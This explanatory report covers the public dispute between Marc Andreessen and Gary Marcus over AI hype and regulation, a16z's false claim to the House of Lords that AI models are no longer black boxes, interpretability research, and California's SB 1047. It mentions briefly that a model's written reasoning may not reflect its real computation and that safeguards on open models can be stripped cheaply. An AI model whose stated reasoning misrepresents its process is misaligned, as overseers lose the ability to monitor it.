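# Marc Andreessen and Gary Marcus: their public dispute over AI hype, safety and regulation

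## Who are Andreessen and Marcus, and what did Marcus object to in Andreessen's essays?

Marc Andreessen and Gary Marcus are prominent in the American debate over artificial intelligence, and they disagree about most of it. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues that AI will do enormous good and that the real danger is fear of it and the laws that fear produces. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that companies oversell today's AI, that it is unreliable, and that governments should regulate it. He has criticised Andreessen by name since 2023. Most of the criticism comes from Marcus, as Andreessen answers critics of AI as a group and doesn't mention Marcus in either of his two long essays on the subject. The dispute began with those essays and later extended to a claim about "black box" models that Andreessen's firm made to the House of Lords, a California AI safety bill called SB 1047,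 and Donald Trump's 2024 campaign.

### The two men

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, which became the foundation of the company Netscape. Ben Thompson recounts this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. In 2009 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, and in 2011 he wrote a much-quoted essay, "Why Software Is Eating the World". He has a financial stake in the outcome of the AI debate. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. In 2023 he also sat on the board of Meta, which builds its own AI models.

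Marcus wrote his doctoral dissertation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. It examined why children say "goed" for "went" and how their learning differs from that of neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots. He has since founded AI companies, including Robust.AI, and writes books and a newsletter. In May 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a US Senate hearing. According to a later AFP profile, both men urged politicians there to consider regulation. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), Marcus says he grew up loving gadgets and soured on the industry mainly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

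Their dispute is largely about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error known as hallucination. Marcus likes to cite a chatbot's false claim that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable and flexible as a person across most tasks, though nobody has an agreed test for it. Both sides use "open-source AI" loosely to mean any model whose trained weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and change.

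### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared on a16z's website on 6 June 2023, three weeks after the Senate hearing. A disclaimer below it attributes the views to Andreessen, not the firm. He starts by observing that smarter people do better at almost everything, from income to parenting, and that human intelligence built the modern world. He argues that AI would extend that intelligence. Every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor, and every adult would have a similar assistant. Scientists would find new medicines faster, wages would rise, and wars would kill fewer people because commanders would make better decisions. He concludes that benefits on this scale give people a moral obligation to their children to develop AI and spread it.

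Andreessen contrasts this with a public mood of "hysterical fear and paranoia", which he considers a moral panic like those over electric light, cars and the internet. He grants that a moral panic can contain a legitimate concern. He then considers five fears about AI, rejecting the first four and accepting the last.

Andreessen argues that the fear of AI killing everyone rests on a category error. AI, he writes, is "math – code – computers, built by people, owned by people, used by people". He says it has no wants or goals because evolution never primed it to fight for survival, and that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He also asks what would falsify the belief in killer AI, and complains that believers mostly answer that he can't prove it won't happen. His demand for a test is fair, but his argument that AI isn't alive is weaker, because a chess program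 isn't alive either and still works steadily towards checkmate. Many of the people he is answering worry about that sort of goal-seeking in a far more capable machine.

The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, pointed out a different problem, that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" and then, a few pages later, describes it as only code. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thought Andreessen had mostly called people names instead of weighing their arguments as he had promised.

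Andreessen answers the second fear, that hate speech and misinformation from AI will ruin society, by asking whose values would decide what counts as harmful. He concedes that every society bans some speech. But he saw the fights over social media moderation up close, and he concludes that any framework for restricting even terrible content brings endless demands for more restriction. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Andreessen also doesn't discuss how much damage AI misinformation might do, only the dangers of restricting it.

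Andreessen's answer on jobs is textbook economics. Machines raise output per worker, prices fall, customers spend their savings on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers at higher wages because each worker now produces more. He applies this reasoning even to an AI that replaces all human labour, but it is weaker there because such an AI may well do the new jobs too. In his second essay he adds David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. This gives a reason to think that people would still find work, but it doesn't establish how much they would earn.

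On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to the whole world, so everyone eventually has the product. His example is Tesla, which moved from sports cars to cheaper ones. But a few people could still have the profits. The second essay again offers firmer evidence, the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that creators of technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates.

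Andreessen accepts one fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He writes that banning AI would be futile because anyone can learn the mathematics and code, and enforcement would require totalitarian surveillance of the world's computers. He argues that existing law already forbids hacking, theft and bioweapons. He says he knows of no proposed bad use "that's not already illegal", and that legislators could ban any that emerged. For defence, he proposes using AI in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and cryptographic signatures that would let people tell real video from fake.

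Andreessen's greatest fear is that China will dominate AI. He says the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control populations at home and abroad. He therefore argues that big companies and start-ups should build as fast as they can, that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, that governments and industry should work together on defence, and that the West should win outright: "We win, they lose." The China premise is important to his argument because it means that any delay, however good the reason, loses ground to a rival.

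### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also offers a theory of why people call for regulation, which he takes from economists' accounts of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, while "bootleggers" made fortunes selling it once the law had removed their legal competitors. In AI, Andreessen argues, the Baptists are true believers in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. He writes that the bootleggers usually win, and gives the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew larger afterward.

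Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate A.I.*, reports that he expanded on this a month later on an a16z podcast. He told the host that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" in which an AI business needs fleets of lawyers. A spokesperson for the firm declined to say which companies he meant, but Altman's was an obvious candidate. On the day the June essay appeared, Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that Altman had recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. Such a scheme could indeed favour companies that can afford the paperwork.

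Andreessen then applies the theory more loosely, saying that anyone who takes a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He mentions universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets, and links to pages at Stanford and the Brookings Institution, among others. Jacobs followed the Stanford link and found researchers who had studied both the benefits and the dangers of AI and had reported plenty of benefits.

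### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), came out on 16 October 2023. It presents his views as a creed, with many sentences beginning "We believe", and AI is one of several subjects. Andreessen endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In the AI debate, "accelerationism" and "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", refer to developing AI as fast as possible with little or no regulation. His list of "patron saints" at the end starts with @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonymous account of a founder of e/acc. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

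Andreessen lists what he opposes under the heading "The Enemy", after the qualification that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", and that draws on old ideas, "many derived from Communism". He also lists stagnation, central planning, monopolies and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. Another entry, "the ivory tower, the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", comes closest to describing an academic like Marcus, though Andreessen names no living critic. a16z reposted its podcast episode on the essay, by Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on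 1 January 2026.

### What Marcus objected to

Gordon's and Guzman's reports on the June essay do not mention Marcus, and no comment he made on it at the time is known, though he may have written one on X or in his newsletter. His earliest known response to Andreessen concerns the manifesto and is reported second-hand in Jones (2023), *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*. "I am a techno-optimist, too," Marcus wrote on X. He added that long-term optimism does not require ignoring risks, but means working on them so that the promised benefits arrive, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

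That short post doesn't address most of the manifesto, including the claim about murder, but it does identify one real weakness. Andreessen had listed "risk management" among the names of the demoralization campaign, yet an engineer who wants a technology to succeed routinely manages its risks. Some of the anger that week was also about manner. Jones observed that Altman, speaking at a conference a day after the manifesto appeared, made points that often differed little in substance from Andreessen's and caused far less outcry.

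Marcus wrote more about this in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, in a chapter that Fortune published as Marcus (2024), *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*. He says some in Silicon Valley want to revive the method of Senator Joe McCarthy, who in the 1950s accused many people of Communism on little or no evidence. His main example is Andreessen's "long, McCarthy-like list" of enemies. Marcus says Andreessen made sure to include Communism, complaining about "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

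Marcus's comparison to McCarthy fails on the most important point because, by Marcus's own account, McCarthy's wrong was naming innocent people without due process, and Andreessen's list accuses nobody by name. Marcus leaves out the sentence about bad people and bad ideas. He also misplaces the quotation about Communists and Luddites, which comes from an earlier passage on economic growth, not from the list of enemies. The charge is still partly right, since Andreessen ties "tech ethics" and "sustainability" to Communism without offering evidence, which is guilt by association even though it targets ideas. The June essay would have supported the charge better because it links to particular institutions as examples of people paid to attack AI, but Marcus didn't use it.

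A few paragraphs on, Marcus calls the whole accelerationist movement "an intellectual failure" because it has not seriously addressed basic questions, such as what happens when advanced technology gets into the wrong hands. This criticism is aimed at e/acc in general and would be wrong about Andreessen, because misuse is the one fear of the five that he accepts, and he gives it a two-part answer. Marcus could have argued that the answer is inadequate, using two examples from his interview with Hendrix. He brought up people who use "nudify" software to make and spread fake nude pictures of teenage girls, and he doubted whether the law protected the victims at all. He also described hiring software that probably discriminates, with no law that lets outsiders audit it. Both examples count against Andreessen's belief that existing law covers every bad use of AI, but Marcus did not use them to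 challenge that belief in either the chapter or the interview.

In the passages about Andreessen, Marcus mostly responds to tone and motives rather than arguments. He even applies the bootlegger theory to accelerationism, writing that its true goal seems to be "to line the pockets of current AI investors and developers". Andreessen does have a stake in AI, and he ends the June essay by saying how glad he and his firm are to back AI engineers. But a stake in the outcome, whether an investor's or a critic's, is a reason to check an argument carefully, not evidence that it is false.

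Elsewhere in the same chapter, Marcus does argue against positions that Andreessen holds, but his targets are other people. He answers the claim that regulation kills start-ups by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that sandwich shops face far more rules than AI companies and still open by the thousand. He treats the warning that China will get the next model first as a lobbying line. He responds to Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had played down the risk of misinformation, by citing robocalls in New Hampshire in January 2024 that used a faked voice of Joe Biden to urge people not to vote.

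Andreessen and Marcus draw opposite lessons from nuclear power. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle for stopping the spread of civilian reactors, "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime", and doesn't want the same to happen with AI. Marcus suggests something closer to the reverse. If companies rush out an underregulated AI product and it causes mayhem, he argues, the public may turn against the technology and set it back by a decade or more, as arguably happened with nuclear energy. If he is right, accelerationists have selfish reasons to want some regulation. This disagreement is more substantial than the exchange about McCarthy, and because it is about causes, historians could in principle help to settle it.

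### Is Marcus a bootlegger?

Andreessen originally defined a bootlegger as a chief executive who stands to gain when rules shut out competitors. Marcus doesn't fit that definition, because he sells no frontier model. He also attacks the companies he should be helping under Andreessen's theory. In the conversation with Hendrix, he accused Microsoft of dropping its commitment to responsible AI once it saw a chance to make money, guessed that OpenAI would become a surveillance company, and named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as perhaps "the worst culprit" among those who talk of doom while racing ahead with AI.

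Marcus is not a Baptist in Andreessen's sense either, meaning a true believer in extinction by AI. He mocks the idea that present systems are about to kill everyone, and he notes that dozens of tech leaders signed a warning about extinction in May 2023 but, as far as he could see, did not slow down at all. Andreessen had noticed the same mismatch, writing "watch their actions, not their words". He thought the builders of AI raised the alarm out of vanity, as a roundabout way to boast of how important their work is. Marcus thinks they do it as marketing, because doom talk makes the product sound powerful and draws attention away from harms that are already here. Both men are suspicious of the laboratories' alarm, but Andreessen wants governments to stand back, while Marcus wants rules for the present harms.

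The looser definition of a bootlegger, anyone paid to spread panic, could perhaps include Marcus, who sells books critical of AI. But it would then include nearly every professional critic, and a matching rule would disqualify investors who praise what they invest in. Andreessen asked believers in killer AI what would falsify their view, but it is hard to say what would falsify the charge that a critic like Marcus is a bootlegger.

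A more careful defender of the theory could set aside Marcus's motives. Andreessen writes that self-interested companies use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. In May 2023 Marcus, an independent scientist, sat next to Altman, the head of OpenAI, while both asked for regulation, and that might have helped Altman get rules that suited OpenAI. This is a reason to check whom any bill favours, but it has no bearing on whether Marcus's complaints about the technology are true. AFP later reported in its profile that Altman had abandoned his calls for caution while Marcus had kept up his criticism.

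### How Andreessen treats his critics

Andreessen does give reasons, and he acknowledges in the June essay that identifying the actors and impugning their motives isn't enough, but he still impugns them at length. He says that people who work as AI safety experts or ethicists are "paid to be doomers". He also calls "AI risk" a cult, introduces it alongside Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and goes through a definition of apocalyptic movements phrase by phrase to show that it fits. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he explained later that month that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". The manifesto is milder in one way, since it invites opponents to join, but it also says they suffer from resentment and treats their fears as something to be explained away.

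Andreessen has blocked some of his critics. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* includes a screenshot of his Twitter account, which had blocked the reporter. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he also permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed him earlier that year and then published counterarguments. Neither case involves Marcus, and there is no known reply to Marcus by name in Andreessen's two essays or in the press coverage of them.

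The closest Andreessen has come to answering Marcus is a remark he made to Stratechery about critics of technology in general. He said that for the first fifteen or twenty years of his career, outsiders dismissed what people like him were building as trivial nonsense, and that in the last ten they had switched to calling it pure evil. He thought both criticisms were wrong. Marcus doesn't fit neatly into either period because he makes a version of both criticisms. Marcus says AI falls far short of what its sellers promise and is already doing harm.

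## Was it true, as a16z told the House of Lords, that AI models are no longer black boxes?

The claim was false. In 2023 a16z told the British Parliament and President Biden that recent advances had solved the black-box problem, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told a US Senate forum the same thing. Casado and the programmer John Carmack, who signed the letter to Biden, have since admitted that the claim was wrong. It took up one sentence in each document, but a16z's argument that open-source AI is safe depended on it.

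### Why people call a trained model a black box

A programmer of ordinary software chooses each instruction and can explain what it is for. The developers of a large language model write a training program, which adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts text well. Nobody decides what any one weight will mean. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such models as "grown, not built". Anyone with access to the computer running the model can see every simulated neuron, every connection, and which neurons activate when the model answers a question, but these don't directly show why it gave that answer.

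Older AI programs were easier to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also contained many numbers, but its engineers could have explained each one and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in "Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superhuman AI.

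Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a trained model mean. By December 2024 the research lab Transluce had demonstrated this kind of work on a common error: chatbots of the time tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The Transluce researchers had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the most active positions were ones that usually responded to dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those positions and the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same fault in a five-line computer program would have been trivial to fix.

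The problem has practical consequences. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of a healthcare chatbot that reassures a patient instead of flagging a serious symptom. Someone would want to know what caused that response and whether it will happen again.

### Why the claim mattered to the case for open-source AI

Casado set out the argument most fully in his Senate submission, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). He called open source "the software world's version of peer review". He said that thousands or even millions of people read the code and find and fix its flaws, and concluded that this scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

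This argument is reasonable for ordinary software, because a competent reader can tell what a line of code does, but it works much less well for AI models. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed among them however many people look. A developer also has few ways to recall or repair an open model after releasing it. The black-box problem is therefore an obvious objection to Casado's argument, and he answered it by saying that the industry had solved the problem.

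He could have made the weaker but more accurate claim that openness lets more people work on the black-box problem. The Transluce researchers were able to look inside Llama because Meta had released its weights, and outsiders can't do the same with a closed model. That access is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that researchers have solved the problem.

### Three versions of one sentence

The letter to Biden came first, or at least became public first. It concerned the president's new executive order on AI and the restrictions the signatories feared it would place on open-source models. McNamara (2023) mentions the letter in *Open Source AI*, a blog post of 3 November, and names Casado among those who submitted it. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, as did Carmack, Meta's Yann LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen and others. Of the three documents, only this one ties Andreessen personally to the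 claim.

a16z used the same sentence in its written evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models. It said that advocates of AI safety rules often bring up the black-box nature of AI models, whose logic is not transparent, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not say which advancements it meant.

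The date of a16z's evidence is a little uncertain. *If Anyone Builds It* places it after the letter to Biden, but techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* says the inquiry's call for evidence ran only from July to September 2023. If both are right, a16z submitted its evidence after the call had closed.

The third version is Casado's own statement, which he submitted on 6 December 2023 to the eighth in a series of Senate forums on AI. He wrote that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". Earlier in the statement, he complained that people who predict doom from AI offer "minimal or no data" and asked for "factual, data-driven analysis".

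a16z seems to have adapted one text for different governments. The passages on academic research and national security in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* closely match Casado's Senate statement, with the United Kingdom mostly substituted for the United States. The firm missed at least one place, and so told a committee of British peers that it was "not hyperbole to assert that America's AI leadership is crucial".

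### Rejection and admission

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer models' internal workings, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. He added, "It's not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation." Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expressed the usual view in 2024 when he said that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Nanda and Gao both work for companies that sell closed models, but it seems unlikely that they were trying to discredit open ones, because they were also admitting that they don't understand their own companies' products.

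Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true. Yudkowsky and Soares, who report both admissions, know of no attempt by a16z or any signatory to correct the record with either government. They are committed opponents of a16z on AI policy, but no correction has come to light elsewhere, nor has any defence of the claim by the firm.

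*Lies and deception*, a 2024 article on a16z's campaign against the California bill SB 1047, says the firm lied. That February, Astral Codex Ten had offered two explanations, in an item preserved in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *A16Z*: either a16z did not understand the basics of a field it invests in, or it was committing perjury. Perjury is the wrong word, since it requires an oath and written evidence to a parliamentary committee is not normally sworn. A third possible explanation is carelessness, which fits Carmack's account and the stray reference to America. It is harder to apply to LeCun, who has spent his career on neural networks and must have known the claim was false if he read it. What Andreessen knew or believed when he signed is unknown. Carelessness could explain how the claim got into the documents, but not why a16z left it there after one of its partners had conceded that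 it was false.

### The most charitable reading

Some real progress came around October 2023, when researchers at Anthropic reported success with sparse autoencoders. This technique uses a second neural network to separate a model's tangled internal activity into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers had used it on a model with a single layer, tiny by commercial standards. Someone who saw only the headlines might have thought that the main problem had been solved.

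Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, thought Anthropic shared some of the blame. He argued in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that the company had oversold its interpretability work, and that this seemed to have led to the claim in a policy memo that the field had solved its problem. Commenters objected that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained to do, and that the error was a16z's. The commenters' argument is stronger. Hype may explain where a16z got the idea, but the firm was advising governments and could have asked any specialist.

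Casper's post also suggests that a solution was still far off six months after the letter. In May 2024 Anthropic published results from a much larger model. Casper had listed ten things the paper might achieve, and judged that it achieved three. The researchers had identified features relevant to safety, which he considered useful, but they had not shown that their method was better than existing ones at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

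a16z explained that by "black box" it meant that the logic behind a model's conclusions is not transparent. It is therefore also hard to defend the claim by using the term in a different sense. Some people call neural networks white boxes because their owners can inspect and change every number in them, and open models are certainly whiter than closed ones in that sense. But developers have always been able to look at their own weights, so this reading would not explain why a16z referred to "recent advancements".

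### What the Lords concluded

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not accept the claim that AI models are no longer black boxes. It explained that people call a model's process a black box because they can't always trace how a given input produces a given output, "though efforts are underway to improve insight into their workings". It listed the difficulty of interpreting these processes among the reasons why nobody could say how soon LLMs would be ready for high-stakes uses such as critical national infrastructure. The witnesses it cited for these problems included Microsoft and Google. The committee thought some improvement was highly likely within three years.

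a16z did better on competition. The committee quoted its warning that large AI businesses must not be allowed to establish "a government-protected cartel", wording that closely follows Andreessen's June 2023 essay. It described regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as a real and growing risk, and asked for stronger governance and transparency in the responsible government department and the AI Safety Institute. It also considered fears of human extinction exaggerated.

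The committee took a middle position on open models. It wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim, favour neither open nor closed models, and avoid stifling "low-risk open access model providers". It also wanted a quick review of the security implications, because dangerous capabilities might spread beyond anyone's control. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, had told the committee that he would be very much in favour of open models if they could stay frozen at their current abilities, but he worried about what the next generation might enable malicious users to do. The committee also called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models, saying that it would be naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

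So a16z got a fair part of what it wanted from the Lords without the help of its false claim that AI models are no longer black boxes, and its arguments about competition didn't depend on that claim. The firm later joined other companies in signing NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which closed by appealing to opportunity, competition, American leadership and the mitigation of risk.

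### What Marcus said about it

Marcus has no known comment on the black-box claim. He doesn't use it in the chapter of *Taming Silicon Valley* that Fortune published, which is about how technology companies mislead the public and governments. He did follow the Lords inquiry to some extent, since he attacked OpenAI's evidence to the same committee in his interview with Hendrix. In his paraphrase, OpenAI had said that it couldn't build its software unless it got other people's work for free.

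Marcus's objection to open-source AI in that chapter is also different. He complains that nobody can track who is generating misinformation with "deliberately unregulated open-source software". That would still be a problem even if researchers understood every number in the model.

Marcus has made a general argument that bears on the episode. In *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, he criticised the first of the Senate forums, in September 2023, for treating chief executives "as rock stars" and largely leaving out independent scientists. He wrote that Washington needs such scientists in the room because Silicon Valley is prone to hype. The Lords inquiry gives his view some support, since the committee had an Oxford computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge, as its specialist adviser and did not repeat a16z's mistake. But the forum at which Casado made the claim included an eminent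 academic, Yoshua Bengio, so a scientist's presence does not guarantee that false statements stay out of the record.

The opacity of AI models also makes one of Marcus's claims hard to test. In 2019 he argued on Twitter that large language models "don't develop robust representations" of how events unfold over time, and in 2024 he said that this remained true. LeCun told him that research had overtaken him years before. Marcus's claim is partly about what happens inside the models, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence for it. Better interpretability could help show whether he was right.

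### Where interpretability stands

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a research journal in September 2025. Its many contributors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Nanda, as well as Casper, who had been very critical of Anthropic's publicity. They disagree about how much the field has achieved but agree that many problems remain unsolved. The same year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledged that researchers did not understand current AI systems.

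Newer models often write out their reasoning in English before they answer, which has unexpectedly given people some help in understanding them. In an interview that Wiblin summarises, Nanda called this "so convenient" but also "very fragile", and warned developers against doing anything that would make the reasoning impossible to monitor. The written reasoning is indirect evidence, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

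Progress in understanding the models' internal workings has been slower. SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* cites a New York Times article on interpretability researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere who were still struggling to map even small parts of their models. One research lead at Google DeepMind had become disillusioned with a popular technique after spending a year on it.

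## How did they divide over California's SB 1047 and tech's turn to Trump?

In 2024 Marcus supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. a16z campaigned against it. Most of the firm's statements about the bill came from Andreessen's colleagues, so they are better evidence of the firm's position than of his own. Some of these statements were false, but others were about real faults that the legislature later fixed. While the bill was still before the legislature, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president, partly because of AI policy. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

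### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

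SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

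Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

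The developer's basic duty was to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, the penalty for a first violation could therefore reach about $10 million, plus any damages.

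The bill divided AI researchers as well as companies. Fortune (2024) reported that July that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it.

### Proof, perjury and start-ups

a16z made its case in June 2024 in an edited podcast interview with one of its general partners. Developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, said Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. This was false. The text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance", and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In a letter of 2 August to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) quoted that same language and complained that it was too vague. That is a fair complaint about a legal standard, but it is a different one from Midha's.

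Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, made the best-known claim about prison, writing that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". In its introduction to Midha's interview, a16z wrote that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator. This was roughly right, because the bill then required a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. Midha went further and spoke of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", which the bill did not create.

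Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out to both organisations on 1 July that perjury requires an intentional lie and that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." a16z conceded in August that this was "generally correct", but argued that executives would have to make uncertain judgements under oath and might face charges if they left out some dire but unlikely outcome. Prosecutors probably wouldn't bring such charges. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a Californian prosecutor would have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false, and that perjury convictions are rare. The legislature removed the perjury clause later in August anyway.

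a16z's claims about start-ups were mostly wrong at the time. It wrote that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors. A few very rich start-ups might have spent that much on a single model. The firm also said that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4 already exceeded a threshold in the bill. But that threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and a16z had compared it with the computing used to train the three models from scratch. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached the 10²⁶ operations that would have brought it under the bill.

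The interviewer in the June podcast went further, saying that the bill's parameters would have made a 1990s Apple Macintosh G4 a national security threat. A G4 performed very roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

a16z had a better argument about the future. As it quoted the bill in August, the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, so falling computing prices could have brought in smaller and smaller companies. The final text added the $10 million minimum. It also let the state revise the computing thresholds from 2027 but left the dollar amounts fixed, apart from inflation.

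### Open-source models

Midha predicted that the bill would leave American open-source AI research "completely crushed". a16z objected mainly to the shutdown duty, which opponents called a kill switch, because a developer that has released a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies. Wiener replied that the duty covered only models still in the developer's control, and that a June amendment had made this "crystal clear".

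a16z's lawyers noticed that in the bill's shutdown provision, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives of a covered model but not to the covered model itself. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so Wiener could read the provision as exempting copies outside the developer's control, but the lawyers' reading was also possible. Brookings, which was otherwise hard on the bill's opponents, called the question ambiguous. *Lies and deception* treats the kill-switch argument as one of a16z's two dominant falsehoods, which seems too harsh for the period before the final amendments. Those amendments added the missing words, and the claim was wrong from then on.

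Midha was also partly right to object that developers would be liable for models that other people had modified. Brookings acknowledges that under the May version, someone could keep altering another company's model without ever taking over the liability. The fine-tuning threshold addressed the most extensive changes.

A real disagreement about open models remained after these corrections. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that releasing a dangerous one was careless. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and punishment only for those who misuse AI. In its letter, a16z added that the law already forbids bioweapons and large cyberattacks, as Andreessen had argued in his 2023 essay. But those laws mainly punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was about what a developer should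 do beforehand.

Wiener also made a mistake in the July letter when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. At that stage, the bill also allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Start-up founders who relied on his letter would have thought the bill was milder than it was.

### Why Marcus supported it

Marcus wanted a tougher bill from the beginning. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, he noted that the bill set up no approval process like the one for new drugs and gave individuals no right to sue. He called it much weaker than what he and Altman had discussed at the Senate in 2023. He compared AI to explosives, which governments don't let people make and sell as they please, even though they are useful. He argued that anyone who can afford a $100 million training run can fill out some paperwork and run a few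 tests.

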